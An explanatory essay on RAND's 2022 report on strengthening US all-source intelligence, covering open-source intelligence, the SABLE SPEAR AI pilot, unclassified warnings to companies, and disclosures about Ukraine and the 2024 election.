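# The 2022 RAND report "Options for Strengthening All-Source Intelligence"

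## What the report is and what it set out to fix

*Options for Strengthening All-Source Intelligence: Substantive Change Is Within Reach*, by Cortney Weinbaum, Bradley Knopp and colleagues, is a 50-page report on how United States intelligence agencies could improve their analysis. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, published it in February 2022. It covers all-source analysis, which combines every available kind of intelligence, secret and public, into one judgment for a president, a general or a diplomat. Analysts do this work across the intelligence community (IC), the US government agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates those agencies.

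The published summary of "Options for Strengthening All-Source Intelligence" starts from the claim that foreign attacks against the United States occur frequently, and it describes the report's ideas for meeting three needs as "game-changing". First, analysts need to notice disinformation campaigns and foreign interference sooner. Foreign interference is covert or deceptive action by a foreign state to affect another country's politics or public opinion. Second, unclassified assessments, which people can read without a security clearance, need to reach everyone who has a use for them, including private companies. Third, analysis needs protection from politicization, the distortion of intelligence judgments to suit a policy, leader or political view.

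The summary does not list those ideas, name a sponsor or describe the method. This account of the 2022 report is based on that summary and the publisher's descriptions, not the full 50 pages, so it does not attribute any particular option to the authors.

### How all-source analysis works

HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes all-source analysis as combining several kinds of intelligence, each of which the analyst uses as evidence to reason toward a claim. For example, suppose the White House wants to know whether a hostile government is about to test a long-range missile.

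Officials first turn the question into requests for collection. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asks its human sources, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) studies satellite images of the launch site. Other staff watch public material, such as state television and notices warning ships away from a stretch of ocean. In the next stage, processing, linguists translate the intercepts and imagery specialists pick out the few pictures that show something new.

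The all-source analyst now has, say, a photograph of fuel trucks near the launch pad, an intercepted order recalling engineers from leave, and a public notice to shipping. Each has an innocent explanation. The trucks could be there for a drill, and the notice could concern a naval exercise. The analyst asks which explanation fits all three, checks each kind of evidence against the others, and drafts a judgment, with moderate confidence, that a test is likely within the week.

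Colleagues in other agencies comment on the draft, and supervisors review it. They hold it to the five standards of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which include objectivity and independence from political considerations. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf wonders whether everyone pays attention to these standards. The finished judgment goes to the White House on paper or in a briefing.

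### Where it can fail

Problems can start before collection begins. ODNI sets national intelligence priorities, but Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018) judged in *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* that these priorities were only loosely connected to budgets and daily work. Managers in each agency largely directed their own collectors. Agencies generally did not catalog their answers to one-off requests, so an analyst could ask for photographs of the launch site without learning that another agency had answered the question weeks before.

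Collected material can also go unexamined. By the same account, NSA translated and passed on only a fraction of the communications it collected, and NGA took in far more images each day than its analysts could view. People elsewhere in the IC had the language skills to help but very limited access to the raw intercepts. In the missile case, the order recalling the engineers might still be untranslated on the day of the launch.

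Some experts conclude from this that the agencies collect too much. Weinbaum and colleagues disagreed in 2018, arguing that the agencies have to collect all the data because the piece they need may be in the part they leave behind. That seems right, but data that nobody has time to search is of no use. The argument holds only if searching and sharing improve along with collection, which Weinbaum and colleagues went on to recommend.

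Experts also tend to see trends that resemble what they have seen before, and they become attached to their earlier assessments. An analyst who has said for years that this government will not test during negotiations has a reason to interpret the fuel trucks as part of a drill. Structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for laying out assumptions and rival explanations, can help. They are part of analytic tradecraft, the methods and standards analysts use to weigh evidence, test explanations and state confidence. But they take time, and analysts with daily deadlines do not always use them.

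*Giving Intelligence Analysts Their Voices Back*, a 2016 War on the Rocks commentary by a RAND author, argues that an onerous process of coordination and review, rather than political pressure, too often waters down analysis. For example, "They will probably launch this week" might become "a launch remains possible". The same process also catches mistakes, so cutting it back would let more of them through.

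Policymakers may not act on a judgment even when it is clear and correct. Jack Davis, a former CIA analyst whom Weinbaum and colleagues quote, observed that an analyst who waits for hard evidence usually warns too late for anyone to act, while one who warns without it may not persuade anyone. Henry Kissinger, speaking as a policymaker, reportedly said, "You warned me, but you did not persuade me." After Russia's invasion of Crimea and the rise of the Islamic State's caliphate, some intelligence officials complained that policymakers had ignored their warnings. Some policymakers replied that the warnings had come too late, or that no workable response existed. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether analysts or policymakers failed, and any proposal to fix "intelligence failure" has to account for that.

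### Three needs and three old problems

RAND's description of the paperback edition frames the 2022 report a little differently from the summary, saying that its ideas address "long-standing challenges" in the use of open sources, analytic tradecraft and politicization. Only politicization appears in both lists, and neither text explains how the other items are connected, though the connections are not hard to guess.

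Unlike a missile test, an interference campaign has no launch pad to photograph, and its first signs are often posts that anyone can read. An analyst who works mainly from secret material may look at those posts last. Weinbaum made this complaint in *The Intelligence Community's Deadly Bias Toward Classified Sources* (2021), a RAND article that appeared between the two papers. She argued that Russia's election interference campaign on social media was visible to everyone except intelligence officers who looked only at classified sources. Noticing such campaigns sooner therefore depends heavily on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is produced from publicly or commercially available information.

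Open sources also matter for the second need. Suppose an airline's route crosses the area where the missile would come down. Its staff need the warning but have no clearance to read it. If the judgment is based on an intercepted order, releasing that judgment could reveal to the other government that someone is listening. The agencies have much less to hide if they can base it on the notice to shipping and commercial satellite photographs. Tradecraft matters here because analysts need agreed rules on how far to trust a public post or a purchased image, and on how to state confidence when they must leave out the secret evidence.

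Politicization can enter intelligence work at almost any point. For example, a president about to open talks may prefer to hear that no test is coming, and an analyst who knows this may feel pressure to say so. Better intelligence collection would not remove that pressure.

The problems are fairly described as "long-standing." *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND study that Gregory Treverton and a co-author published in 2008, looked at the changes that followed the intelligence reform law of December 2004. These included a new Open Source Center and a new senior post that was supposed to become a hub for developing tradecraft. The study described the changes as promising but just the beginnings. Fourteen years later, RAND was still publishing on open sources and tradecraft as unsolved problems, which is evidence against expecting a new office to solve them.

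### The authors and their evidence

Three of the report's four authors had previously worked in intelligence agencies. Cortney Weinbaum began her career as an intelligence officer developing systems to collect radio-frequency and electromagnetic signals, according to her profile at the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, where she serves on the advisory committee. She has a physics degree and has studied unclassified intelligence at RAND. Bradley M. Knopp has the longest record. His RAND profile credits him with more than 33 years of experience and a senior executive post at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency. For over 11 of those years he was its intelligence officer for Europe, directly supporting the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

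According to her Institute for Corean-American Studies profile, Soo Kim was a North Korea analyst at the CIA, where she specialized in decision-making and regime propaganda. Yuliya Shokh's background is less clear from public sources, but RAND lists two other 2022 works by Shokh on "information confrontation", a Russian concept of struggle in the information sphere. So the team had people who knew propaganda and Russian information doctrine as well as people who knew how the agencies run.

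That group is well placed to identify where the system gets held up. It is less clear that they would know what a company or a state election office wants from an unclassified assessment, unless they asked.

The report's number, RR-A1245-1, places it in RAND's research report series. In a note that accompanies reports such as Alkire, Tingstad and colleagues (2016), *Leveraging the Past to Prepare for the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, RAND says that all reports in the series undergo rigorous peer review. This review checks the quality of the research, but it cannot show that a reform would work once an agency tried it.

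### The 2018 forerunner

The origins of the 2018 paper are much better documented. In 2017 Weinbaum and four co-authors held a workshop with RAND colleagues, including Knopp, who had worked in the IC, the Defense Department, the State Department and congressional committees. They asked which important intelligence topics nobody was addressing and where the IC had blind spots. The Defense Department funded the work but did not direct it. Weinbaum and colleagues called the paper exploratory and said they had conducted no new research, so it is best read as the considered opinion of experienced insiders. They wrote it for intelligence leaders, and it covers five subjects.

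| Subject | Problem in 2018 | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warning | Weak methods for threats that build slowly or have no precedent | New tradecraft and training, and a directive on warning |
| The path from tasking to delivery | Each agency directs, stores and processes its own collection | Central direction, with the agencies still doing the work |
| Security and counterintelligence | Officers took on insider-threat duties without matching resources | Management of security across the whole IC |
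| Publicly available information | A bias toward secrets, and no settled tradecraft for public material | Open sources as a normal part of all-source work |
| Surging in a crisis | Difficulty in shifting people and collection quickly | Arrangements that allow a surge before the crisis comes |

The chapter on warning covers the dispute over who in the IC should be responsible for it. From 1979 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the IC's long-term assessments, had a senior officer responsible for warning. Critics said that a single office let everyone else neglect the job. In 2011 the IC abolished the post and made warning the duty of all analysts, and other critics then said that nobody was accountable for a missed warning. Weinbaum and colleagues saw reasonable arguments on both sides and concluded that structure probably mattered less than method.

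The traditional method was a list of indicators, such as the fuel trucks in the missile case. Such a list works only for an event that someone has already imagined. "Options for Strengthening All-Source Intelligence" proposed that analysts also use techniques for testing assumptions, sketch several plausible futures along with the signs that would point to each, and pool the forecasts of many people. The National Intelligence Council was already using a prediction market that had begun as a government research project. The difficulty was getting analysts who already had too much to read to use such tools in their daily work.

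The changes vary greatly in difficulty. The Director of National Intelligence could issue a directive on warning, and agency heads could tell their data-science offices to make warning a priority, a step the report calls easy. Training and hiring cost money, so they would involve Congress. The report does not treat more money as the solution to problems between tasking and delivery. The intelligence community had $70.7 billion in fiscal year 2016, and the report cites a congressional researcher's caution that a 50 percent larger budget would not make analysis 50 percent better. Its proposals would instead require agencies to give up control. It suggests that a new ODNI body might need "super user" access to every agency's sources, including the most closely guarded material, and the power to direct the whole process. It does not say whether this would take a new law.

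An agency has good reasons to resist. One disloyal employee could do the most damage in a body that has access to everything, and the authors devoted a separate chapter to leaks and insider threats. They also proposed to deliver analysis centrally, because decision-makers had to sort through hundreds of assessments a day, some of them contradictory. But contradictory assessments can be useful, because if one office sends out the IC's answer and it is wrong or slanted, the error reaches everyone at once. The authors would have kept dissenting views in the central product, though busy readers may not get that far.

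Favere (2024), writing from inside the CIA, cites the 2018 paper's chapters on warning and on public information in *Debating Open Source*, an article in the agency's journal. She does not mention the 2022 report in her notes.

Judging by its summary, the 2022 report covers less ground than the 2018 paper. It focuses on analysis and drops security and crisis surges, but keeps open sources, tradecraft and earlier warning. It also treats politicization as a problem in its own right and covers getting assessments to customers outside government who hold no clearance. Neither subject was among the five in the 2018 paper, which mostly treated policymakers and military commanders as the customers whom the IC should serve faster and better.

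## Open sources, automation and earlier warning of foreign interference

The first need in the 2022 report is earlier warning of foreign interference and disinformation. In the published summary, Weinbaum and colleagues do not mention artificial intelligence (AI), automation or data tools.

Weinbaum had been more specific ten months earlier, in her 2021 RAND article on the bias toward classified sources. She wrote that plans already existed for the kinds of unclassified material agencies could take in, and for using algorithms and automation to do it at scale. She saw inertia as the problem and thought the new administration and Congress could finally act. The article is good evidence of Weinbaum's thinking, but not of what she and her three co-authors later recommended.

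### Why public signs go unread

Weinbaum's main example is Russia's election interference campaign on social media, which reached the United Kingdom, Ukraine and France before the United States. US elected officials later said they had not had adequate warning. In another of her examples, senior government advisers wanted Congress to create a center to translate important Chinese documents, although the government already had an open source center, which had shut down its own website. She also points out that the people who overran the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 had announced their intentions in public.

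Favere blames the way the agencies divide the work. Few people outside the Open Source Enterprise, the CIA office for public material, had any responsibility for using such material, and that office had lost scope and priority under several presidents. She also quotes a related criticism from the 2018 RAND paper, that agencies often treat public information as "another stovepipe", a separate channel beside intercepts and satellite images, when it should be a foundation for every analytic product. In the missile case, the analyst would wait for an open-source officer to send over the notice to shipping instead of starting with it.

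January 6 is the weaker example. It was a domestic event, and US law limits what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, so a bias toward secrets is only one possible explanation for missing it. The Russian example is better, but the posts, though public, did not reveal who was behind them. Interference is covert or deceptive by definition, so an analyst may need an intercept or a human source to connect a public post to a secret sponsor. Open sources are also easy to contaminate. HSToday describes them as the most plentiful kind of information but also, increasingly, the most "corruptible and misleading".

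Weinbaum's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about which sources analysts should use first. Public material can help them notice unusual activity early, and secret material can then help establish who is behind it. Analysts who start with secret material may never think to ask about the activity.

### SABLE SPEAR

No team of people can read public material at that scale without automation. The most detailed public account of an attempt to automate such work concerns drugs rather than propaganda. Craig Dudley, a division chief at DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, described Project SABLE SPEAR in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence (2021). In 2019 Brian Drake, who led a team of all-source analysts studying the illicit fentanyl trade, asked Dudley to back a small Silicon Valley start-up that was applying AI to intelligence problems.

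Fentanyl suited the experiment because the usual methods worked poorly on it. As Drake explained in Defense One's *Military Scientists Harness AI To Fight Synthetic Opioids* (2019), analysts can estimate cocaine production because coca grows on a limited amount of land. People can make fentanyl almost anywhere, in any quantity, and illegal producers often pose as legal ones.

The analysts expected to have trouble following the AI specialists, so two NGA data scientists went with them to meet the company in Palo Alto. The team asked the company to expose the networks distributing illicit fentanyl. The company could use only open sources and had to show its evidence to the standard analysts follow when they cite sources in finished reports. The data came from 43 million websites, 8 million bills of lading (cargo receipts), a billion satellite images and about 20 other sources.

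The software extracted email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and business records from the websites, then compared them with the other data. If the satellite image of a seller's address showed a vacant field, Drake's team took that as a strong sign of deception. The software also compared the code behind the websites. Web developers reuse their own work, so if five apparently unrelated sellers had sites with the same unusual combination of code, they probably belonged to one network. Once the company had identified the pattern that marked an illicit seller, it could search the rest of the internet for it.

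The team then ranked the sellers with a "criminality index". A seller who had posted 30 advertisements for fentanyl scored higher than one who had posted four, and also offering cocaine and counterfeit documents raised the score.

After four months, the firm had found twice as many companies, five times as many people and ten times as many illicit activities as DIA's analysts had. According to Fortune (2024), US officials shared the results with the authorities in Beijing and urged a crackdown. The firm also used generative AI to write evidence summaries for potential criminal cases, three years before the release of ChatGPT.

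These figures are impressive, but they count what the company identified, and Dudley reports that his analysts rejected some of those entities as false positives. He says the company used their feedback to correct its algorithms, but he gives no error rate. He also had an interest in the outcome, having accepted an agency award on the team's behalf. Drake told a conference in August 2019 that the project was producing more targets than law enforcement could act on, which limits the benefit of finding leads faster.

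Dudley's article in Studies in Intelligence describes other obstacles. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies each had reasons to withhold data from the other. Buying commercial data could take months, by which time it was probably irrelevant. Copying public data onto classified networks added a delay, during which a web page might vanish. The IC based its directives and training on the assumption that a human analyst did the work. Dudley thought that adopting the method widely would mean shifting billions of dollars.

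SABLE SPEAR's method was also limited in principle, because it could only identify which things occur together. Dudley places this on the lowest rung of a "ladder" borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The middle rung is predicting what an action would change, and the top rung is imagining how things might have been otherwise. Dudley wanted experiments on the middle rung, such as estimating how a network would change if police removed one seller. He thought the top rung would remain the job of human analysts.

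Some of this would carry over to foreign interference. Shared code could expose a group of fake news sites as easily as a group of fake pharmacies. But while an advertisement for fentanyl is itself evidence of a crime, most of the millions of angry political posts are legal, and a post is interference only if a foreign state is covertly behind it.

The privacy rule would be a bigger problem. Dudley's team told the company to assume that everyone it found was a US person, and to withhold their identity from intelligence customers until the evidence showed otherwise. This sensible protection would also cover a foreign operative posing as a voter in Ohio until someone proved that the operative was foreign, which is what analysts would want the tool to help them discover. A looser rule would expose more real Americans to government scrutiny for what they say about politics. SABLE SPEAR did not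 involve that tradeoff, so its success is not much evidence that the same approach would be acceptable for disinformation.

### The analyst's place in the process

Dudley later concluded that the trouble had a more fundamental cause than data sharing. In *The Prevailing Narratives About Open-Source Intelligence Are Misguided*, Dudley and Clopper (2023) call the experiment "largely a punitive journey" and blame the way the IC organizes analysis. Cheryl Clopper is an engineer at MITRE, the nonprofit that published the paper and runs research centers for the US government.

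Under the usual process, the all-source analyst decides what is unknown and writes a formal request. An open-source collector looks for the missing information and sends it back, and the analyst combines it with what is already known. Dudley and Clopper say that analysts spend most of their time this way, establishing what is happening, when their judgment is more useful for working out what it means. They want algorithms to assemble the public data where it is already stored. Analysts would work with data scientists to define what the system looks for, then check its results. In the missile case, the system might match the notice to shipping with commercial images of the fuel trucks overnight, and the analyst would start the morning by asking whether this was a test or a drill.

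That is attractive for questions with a plain factual answer, such as where a military unit is. It is harder to apply to interference, because deciding that 500 accounts form a foreign campaign is already a judgment. Dudley and Clopper also expect algorithms to determine whether a piece of data is true as soon as they process it, which seems much too optimistic for material produced to deceive.

Favere is skeptical of the public debate for more practical reasons. She spent 15 years at the Open Source Enterprise and its predecessor, and she observes that few of the prominent advocates of change have been open-source officers. They write about technology and organization charts but leave out the questions she and her colleagues argued over: how much sorting and explaining public data needs before another analyst can use it, which format and delivery system will get it to that analyst at the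 right time, and whether open-source work should center on data analysis or on knowledge of a country's media, language and history.

If a system flags 10,000 suspicious posts in Serbian, an analyst with an hour until a deadline cannot do much with them. A paragraph from a colleague who knows which Belgrade news sites routinely repeat Russian state media may be more useful, even though it covers far less material. Favere calls AI promising, but also a "shiny object" that deserves some skepticism.

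SABLE SPEAR supports her view, even though the project was meant to show what machines could do. It still needed experts' time for curation and delivery, because Drake's analysts had to validate the company's findings and help design an interface before they could turn the data into strategic intelligence.

### Whether to create an open-source agency

Most of the public argument is about who should be responsible for open-source work. One group would give much of it to the private sector. Jeffrey Stoff, a former CIA officer whom Favere cites, argues that the law bars intelligence agencies from large amounts of commercially available data because it includes information on Americans. He and other former officers propose a government-funded consortium that would supply research and tools to the IC. A consortium might get around the legal limit, but paying someone else to hold the data would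 not remove the privacy concern behind it.

Others would keep the work in the existing agencies but improve it. Members of a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended a shared collection and processing system that uses AI. One of them, Emily Harding, warned that all-source analysts would probably be unwilling to adopt such tools.

The boldest proposal is a separate OSINT agency. Amy Zegart of Stanford and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, compare the present arrangement to keeping the air force inside the army. Chris Rasmussen, an NGA officer, would put the new agency outside the IC because he expects any organization that handles secrets to fund secret intelligence first. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, also favors a dedicated open-source entity. A commentary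 in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, suggests a single Open Source Center for the whole IC and a technology office to build tools for everyone in it.

An agency with its own budget would solve the funding problem that Rasmussen describes. It would do less about the "stovepipe" and might make it worse, since an analyst who ignores reports from the Open Source Enterprise could also ignore reports from a new agency. The Open Source Center, set up after the 2004 reform law, did not end complaints about the stovepipe. Requiring every analyst to start with public material, and giving them the training and network access to do it, would be a less dramatic change but would better address the problem Weinbaum described.

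Favere does not choose between these options. She calls senior leaders' failure to settle the matter a healthy sign, because nobody has explained the need clearly enough to justify the expense. Yet she also asks today's OSINT leaders to press for a solution, because she thinks wider understanding will not come without direction from the top. The two positions are hard to reconcile, but her point about the missing explanation is good. Earlier warning of foreign interference would be a much more specific purpose than "more OSINT".

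### Plans and tools since 2022

In March 2024, ODNI released an OSINT strategy for 2024–2026. According to Favere, its purpose was to establish governance across the IC. The Army and the State Department have their own open-source strategies, and NGA publishes unclassified reporting through a project called Tearline. These efforts are consistent with Weinbaum's argument, though that does not mean her work caused them. But six months after the ODNI strategy appeared, Favere wrote that conflicting visions and timid leadership had held OSINT back.

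More recently, in mid-2026, the CIA reorganized its technology and purchasing offices to adopt AI, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Its digital innovation office became the Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity and data infrastructure. The agency also wants to buy commercial technology more quickly, and plans to draw on a $1 billion Amazon incentive program for moving intelligence agencies' systems to the cloud. Faster purchasing would help with one of the obstacles Dudley met, but the reorganization does not by itself help analysts spot an interference campaign.

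CIA director John Ratcliffe has openly accepted some risk in adopting AI. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," he said (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*), though this is a forecast rather than a measured saving. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) lists DIA among the agencies changing to adopt AI rapidly.

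SABLE SPEAR, by contrast, was a working tool with published results. But those results are seven years old and AI has improved greatly since, so an agency cannot use them to predict how well a system it buys today will perform.

The agencies are under pressure to change quickly. A second commentary in The Cipher Brief argues that they supply a shrinking share of what leaders read, because companies now sell satellite images, signals data and AI-supported analysis to anyone who can pay. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without radical change the IC could become obsolete before it notices.

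The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025) identified two promising uses of AI for warning. One is to track signs of coming conflict more accurately by using more data of more kinds. The other is to lay out possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect. The project was writing about conflict, but the second use might also suit disinformation. Within an hour of a disputed election, a system could list the false stories a hostile state is likely to spread, and analysts could start looking for them.

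### What an analyst should check

Weinbaum returned to methods in *Intelligence Officers Have an Ethical Responsibility to Use Tradecraft* (2024). The article treats sound method as a personal duty, which an officer cannot pass to a technology, an ombudsman or a senior manager, or fulfill merely by using Intelligence Community Directive 203, the IC's analytic standards, as a checklist. This principle clearly applies to anyone who uses a tool like SABLE SPEAR, although the article is not a guide to AI.

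In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot watch an enemy's missile site in person, and so relies on an intelligence service to watch it and interpret what it sees. If an analyst passes part of that work to software, the policymaker is relying on the software too, perhaps without knowing it.

The analyst should therefore know how often the tool's flags are wrong. For example, a system might scan a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a foreign campaign. If it catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the genuine accounts, it will flag 900 foreign accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct. An analyst who reported all 10,890 as foreign would be making a serious mistake, even though the tool is good. An analyst cannot detect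 this problem from counts like those from SABLE SPEAR, because false positives raise the count.

Someone also has to measure those error rates on the kind of case the system will be used for. A system that performs well on fentanyl sellers may do badly on political accounts, and one that detects last year's Russian methods may miss this year's Chinese ones. Shortly before the 2022 report appeared, RAND's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) still recommended more work on how to do such testing.

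DIA was right to insist that the company show the evidence behind each result, since an analyst who can open the original post or cargo receipt can look for an innocent explanation. The analyst also has to ask whether someone planted the material. Drake assumed that illegal sellers would put false information into any dataset that might expose them, and a foreign intelligence service can do the same with far more skill and money.

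Many analysts may not have the knowledge this takes. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) argues for training them in AI literacy. They also have to keep their older skills, because an analyst who has never traced a network by hand will find it hard to tell when the software has traced one wrongly. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) advises the Air Force to plan for the possibility that its analysts' skills will decline as AI takes over more of the work. It suggests building practice datasets so that analysts can still learn to recognize useful information themselves.

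## Unclassified assessments for people outside government

The second need Weinbaum and colleagues identify in the 2022 report is wider access to unclassified assessments, for private companies as well as officials. In their published summary, they do not say who would write or distribute the assessments, or which rules would have to change.

Companies belong on the list because foreign disinformation spreads largely on platforms they own and may target a manufacturer, a newspaper or a political campaign. A warning that goes only to officials with clearances often reaches no one who can take down a fake account or answer the rumor it spreads.

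### How classification can hold back a warning

Suppose a company plans to build a lithium refinery in Nevada. A foreign government whose firms dominate the market hires a contractor to run 300 fake accounts in the names of local residents, posting that the plant will poison the groundwater. NSA intercepts a message in which an official approves the contractor's payment.

NSA's report on the message is secret, and the company's head of security has no clearance. She cannot apply for one on her own, because a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her, and investigators must then check her background. The company may employ an engineer who holds a clearance for defense work, but he must also have a "need to know", meaning that his official duties require this particular information. Even if officials made an exception for him, he could not repeat what he read to the chief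 executive or to the staff who answer the rumors.

NSA could write a version that leaves out the intercept. But once the company announces that a foreign government is behind the accounts, the contractor will wonder how the company found out. If only four people saw the payment message, they will soon stop using that channel, and NSA may lose a source of information about arms sales as well. An official could reasonably decide not to take that risk for a refinery.

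If officials do agree to release something, the agency that collected the intercept and any other agency whose material appears in the report have to review the wording. Lawyers check what it reveals about Americans. This may take a month, but the county votes on the building permit in three weeks. Reviews of reports on bigger subjects can take much longer. The IC released a declassified report on the origins of COVID-19 long after the public had heard both leading explanations.

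Somebody also has to realize that the company might need the information. An analyst who writes for policymakers may treat the intercept as news about another country's trade policy and never consider whether a firm in Nevada should know about it.

Removing the secret source might not solve the problem, because agencies also restrict work that contains no secrets. A commentary in The Cipher Brief calls the IC's open-source work "chronically overclassified" and says that most of it goes to a limited number of cleared officials.

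### Writing from public sources at the start

Agencies have traditionally written the secret report first and then cut it down. Some reports carry a "tear line", and the text below it is a version that more people may read. NGA's Tearline project takes its name from this practice, but its authors use no secret material.

Those authors come from universities and nonprofit groups. NGA gives them access to commercial satellite images and other unclassified data, reviews their methods and suggests improvements. It does not control their conclusions, and the authors keep the copyright. At first, only verified government users, allies, and academic and private partners who had a sponsor could use the original app. NGA later opened Tearline to the general public, and the articles now also appear on ODNI's public website.

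The second Tearline yearbook (NGA, 2025), released that June, highlights 14 articles. One uses recent satellite images and interviews with former detainees to show that a North Korean camp for political prisoners, which the government said it had closed 20 years earlier, was still active. Others cover Russian oil and gas projects in North Africa and Chinese investment in Namibia.

Tearline's articles are useful and anyone can read them, but they would not have helped the refinery. NGA says that Tearline is not meant for following events as they happen, and contributors propose their own subjects. The articles also represent their authors' views, not the government's, so a company could not cite one as an official finding that a foreign state was attacking it.

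Chris Rasmussen, who created Tearline, wants the IC to work in the same order when it makes its own judgments. *How the Intelligence Community Has Held Back Open-Source Intelligence* (Rasmussen, 2024) proposes an official series of reports that ODNI would host on unclassified networks. Analysts would first answer a question from public sources alone and publish the result as widely as possible. They would then put anything that only secret sources could add into a classified annex, linked to the public report by registration numbers. Rasmussen thinks the IC already has enough people for this, because it employs tens of thousands of analysts, more than the combined reporters and editors of several of the largest American news organizations.

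In the refinery case, analysts could report within days that the 300 accounts all appeared in the same month and post the same sentences, and the company could read that immediately. The intercept would go in the annex, probably along with the name of the government responsible. The company wouldn't need the name for some purposes, since a platform can remove accounts for pretending to be Nevadans without knowing who paid for them.

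A harder problem is that analysts who have read the intercept may describe the public evidence with more confidence than it deserves, and readers would have no way to tell. A foreign intelligence service might also infer from an unusually confident report that its communications were not secure. Having different analysts write the public report would help, but it would take more staff than Rasmussen's plan suggests.

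### The disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine

The RAND report came out in February 2022, the month Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, so it could not draw on the outcome. Over the preceding winter, the United States and the United Kingdom had disclosed secret intelligence about Russia's plans faster and more often than before, according to *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023). In December 2021 an unnamed US official warned that Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with an estimated 175,000 troops. Another official told the *New York Times* that Russia planned to fake a video as a pretext for invading. Officials also briefed allied governments privately but did not share the raw intercepts with many of the European ones.

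The disclosures did not stop the invasion, and Huminski doubts that any could have. He sees convincing allies as a more important goal than deterrence, and the campaign did better at that. Germany and France remained skeptical, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and partly because Washington would not show them everything. Even so, Huminski thinks the warnings prepared the allies to respond faster once the war began. Exposing the plan for a fake video may have made Russia drop it, though this is impossible to prove. The campaign had far less effect in India, China and much of the developing world.

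Public sources made the warnings more believable. Outsiders could follow Russian units through commercial satellite images, soldiers' Telegram posts and, reportedly, their dating profiles. These sources could show that an army was on the border, but not whether Vladimir Putin had decided to use it. Rasmussen's method would therefore have produced about half of the assessment. The judgment about Putin's decision, which allies doubted most, would have stayed in the annex.

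The episode shows that agencies can release secrets quickly when a president wants them to, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so for less urgent matters. William Burns, then the CIA director, said officials would have to be careful about using the approach elsewhere, for instance on cyber threats. Huminski describes an audience of governments and the general public, and does not discuss whether companies with staff or factories in Ukraine received warnings they could act on.

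### The warnings about the 2024 election

The 2024 election is a closer test, because agencies routinely issued warnings about disinformation. ODNI had set up the Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2022 to coordinate work on foreign influence. Before the election, the center joined the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, in issuing regular public updates, according to another commentary in The Cipher Brief. The center described foreign states' methods and pointed to specific deepfake videos, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. It also published the government's procedure for notifying people affected by a threat.

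The Record's *Foreign influence operations will expand before election and linger afterward* describes a press call on October 22, two weeks before the vote, in which officials blamed Russia for a video of a supposed former student making accusations against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. The video had spread widely the week before. A week is very fast for an intelligence agency, but most people who were going to see the video had probably already seen it.

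The officials also shared a memo from earlier that month, which ODNI (2024) had declassified on October 16. In it, analysts reported that a Russian military intelligence unit had tried to recruit a probably unwitting American to organize protests. They judged that China, Iran and Russia could get into some election networks but would probably not try to change vote counts. The analysts recommended warning the public about false stories in advance, or "prebunking" them.

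ODNI withheld large parts of the memo, and on the call officials would not say whether particular states were targets. A county clerk would have learned what kind of threat to expect, but not whether that county was likely to face it. CISA's official gave voters more practical advice, saying that some polling places would lose power and attackers might knock a results website offline, but that neither would affect the counting of votes.

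It is hard to know how much difference any of this made. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CNN (2026) that the country had avoided disaster largely because of procedures and tools dating from the first Trump administration. He may be right, but public warnings were only one part of the defenses he was crediting. The press call gave journalists an official source for saying that the Walz video was Russian, but it is unclear whether that changed the mind of anyone who had believed the video.

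### Costs of going public

Huminski thinks some of the Ukraine disclosures were so specific that they could only have come from well-placed agents or compromised Russian communications. He expects that Moscow has searched for both. If it found them, the public may never hear of it, so outsiders are likely to see the benefits of a disclosure more clearly than the harm.

Public warnings can also be wrong or sound too certain. Huminski cites the Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, which found that government statements expressed more certainty about Iraq's weapons than the intelligence assessments did. Companies can also have a motive to repeat a mistaken warning. Suppose 40 of the 300 accounts in Nevada belong to real ranchers who are worried about their wells. If an official statement called the refinery company's critics foreign agents, the company would want to repeat it,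 and a correction a month later would do little to help the ranchers. Analysts writing for a company should therefore state how sure they are about the different accounts, and the agency should be ready to correct the assessment in public.

Officials can also choose what to release for political reasons. In a televised address on July 16, 2026, President Trump alleged that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House declassified a large amount of election intelligence to support him. Curlee (2026) writes in *What They Want to Hear* that the White House used raw reports to overrule the IC's conclusion that China had not tried to affect the result. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council staff under Biden and Trump, points to a three-page CIA note with no date, no author's office and no description of its sources. She also fears that information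 from people who risk their lives to inform the CIA will end up on a White House website.

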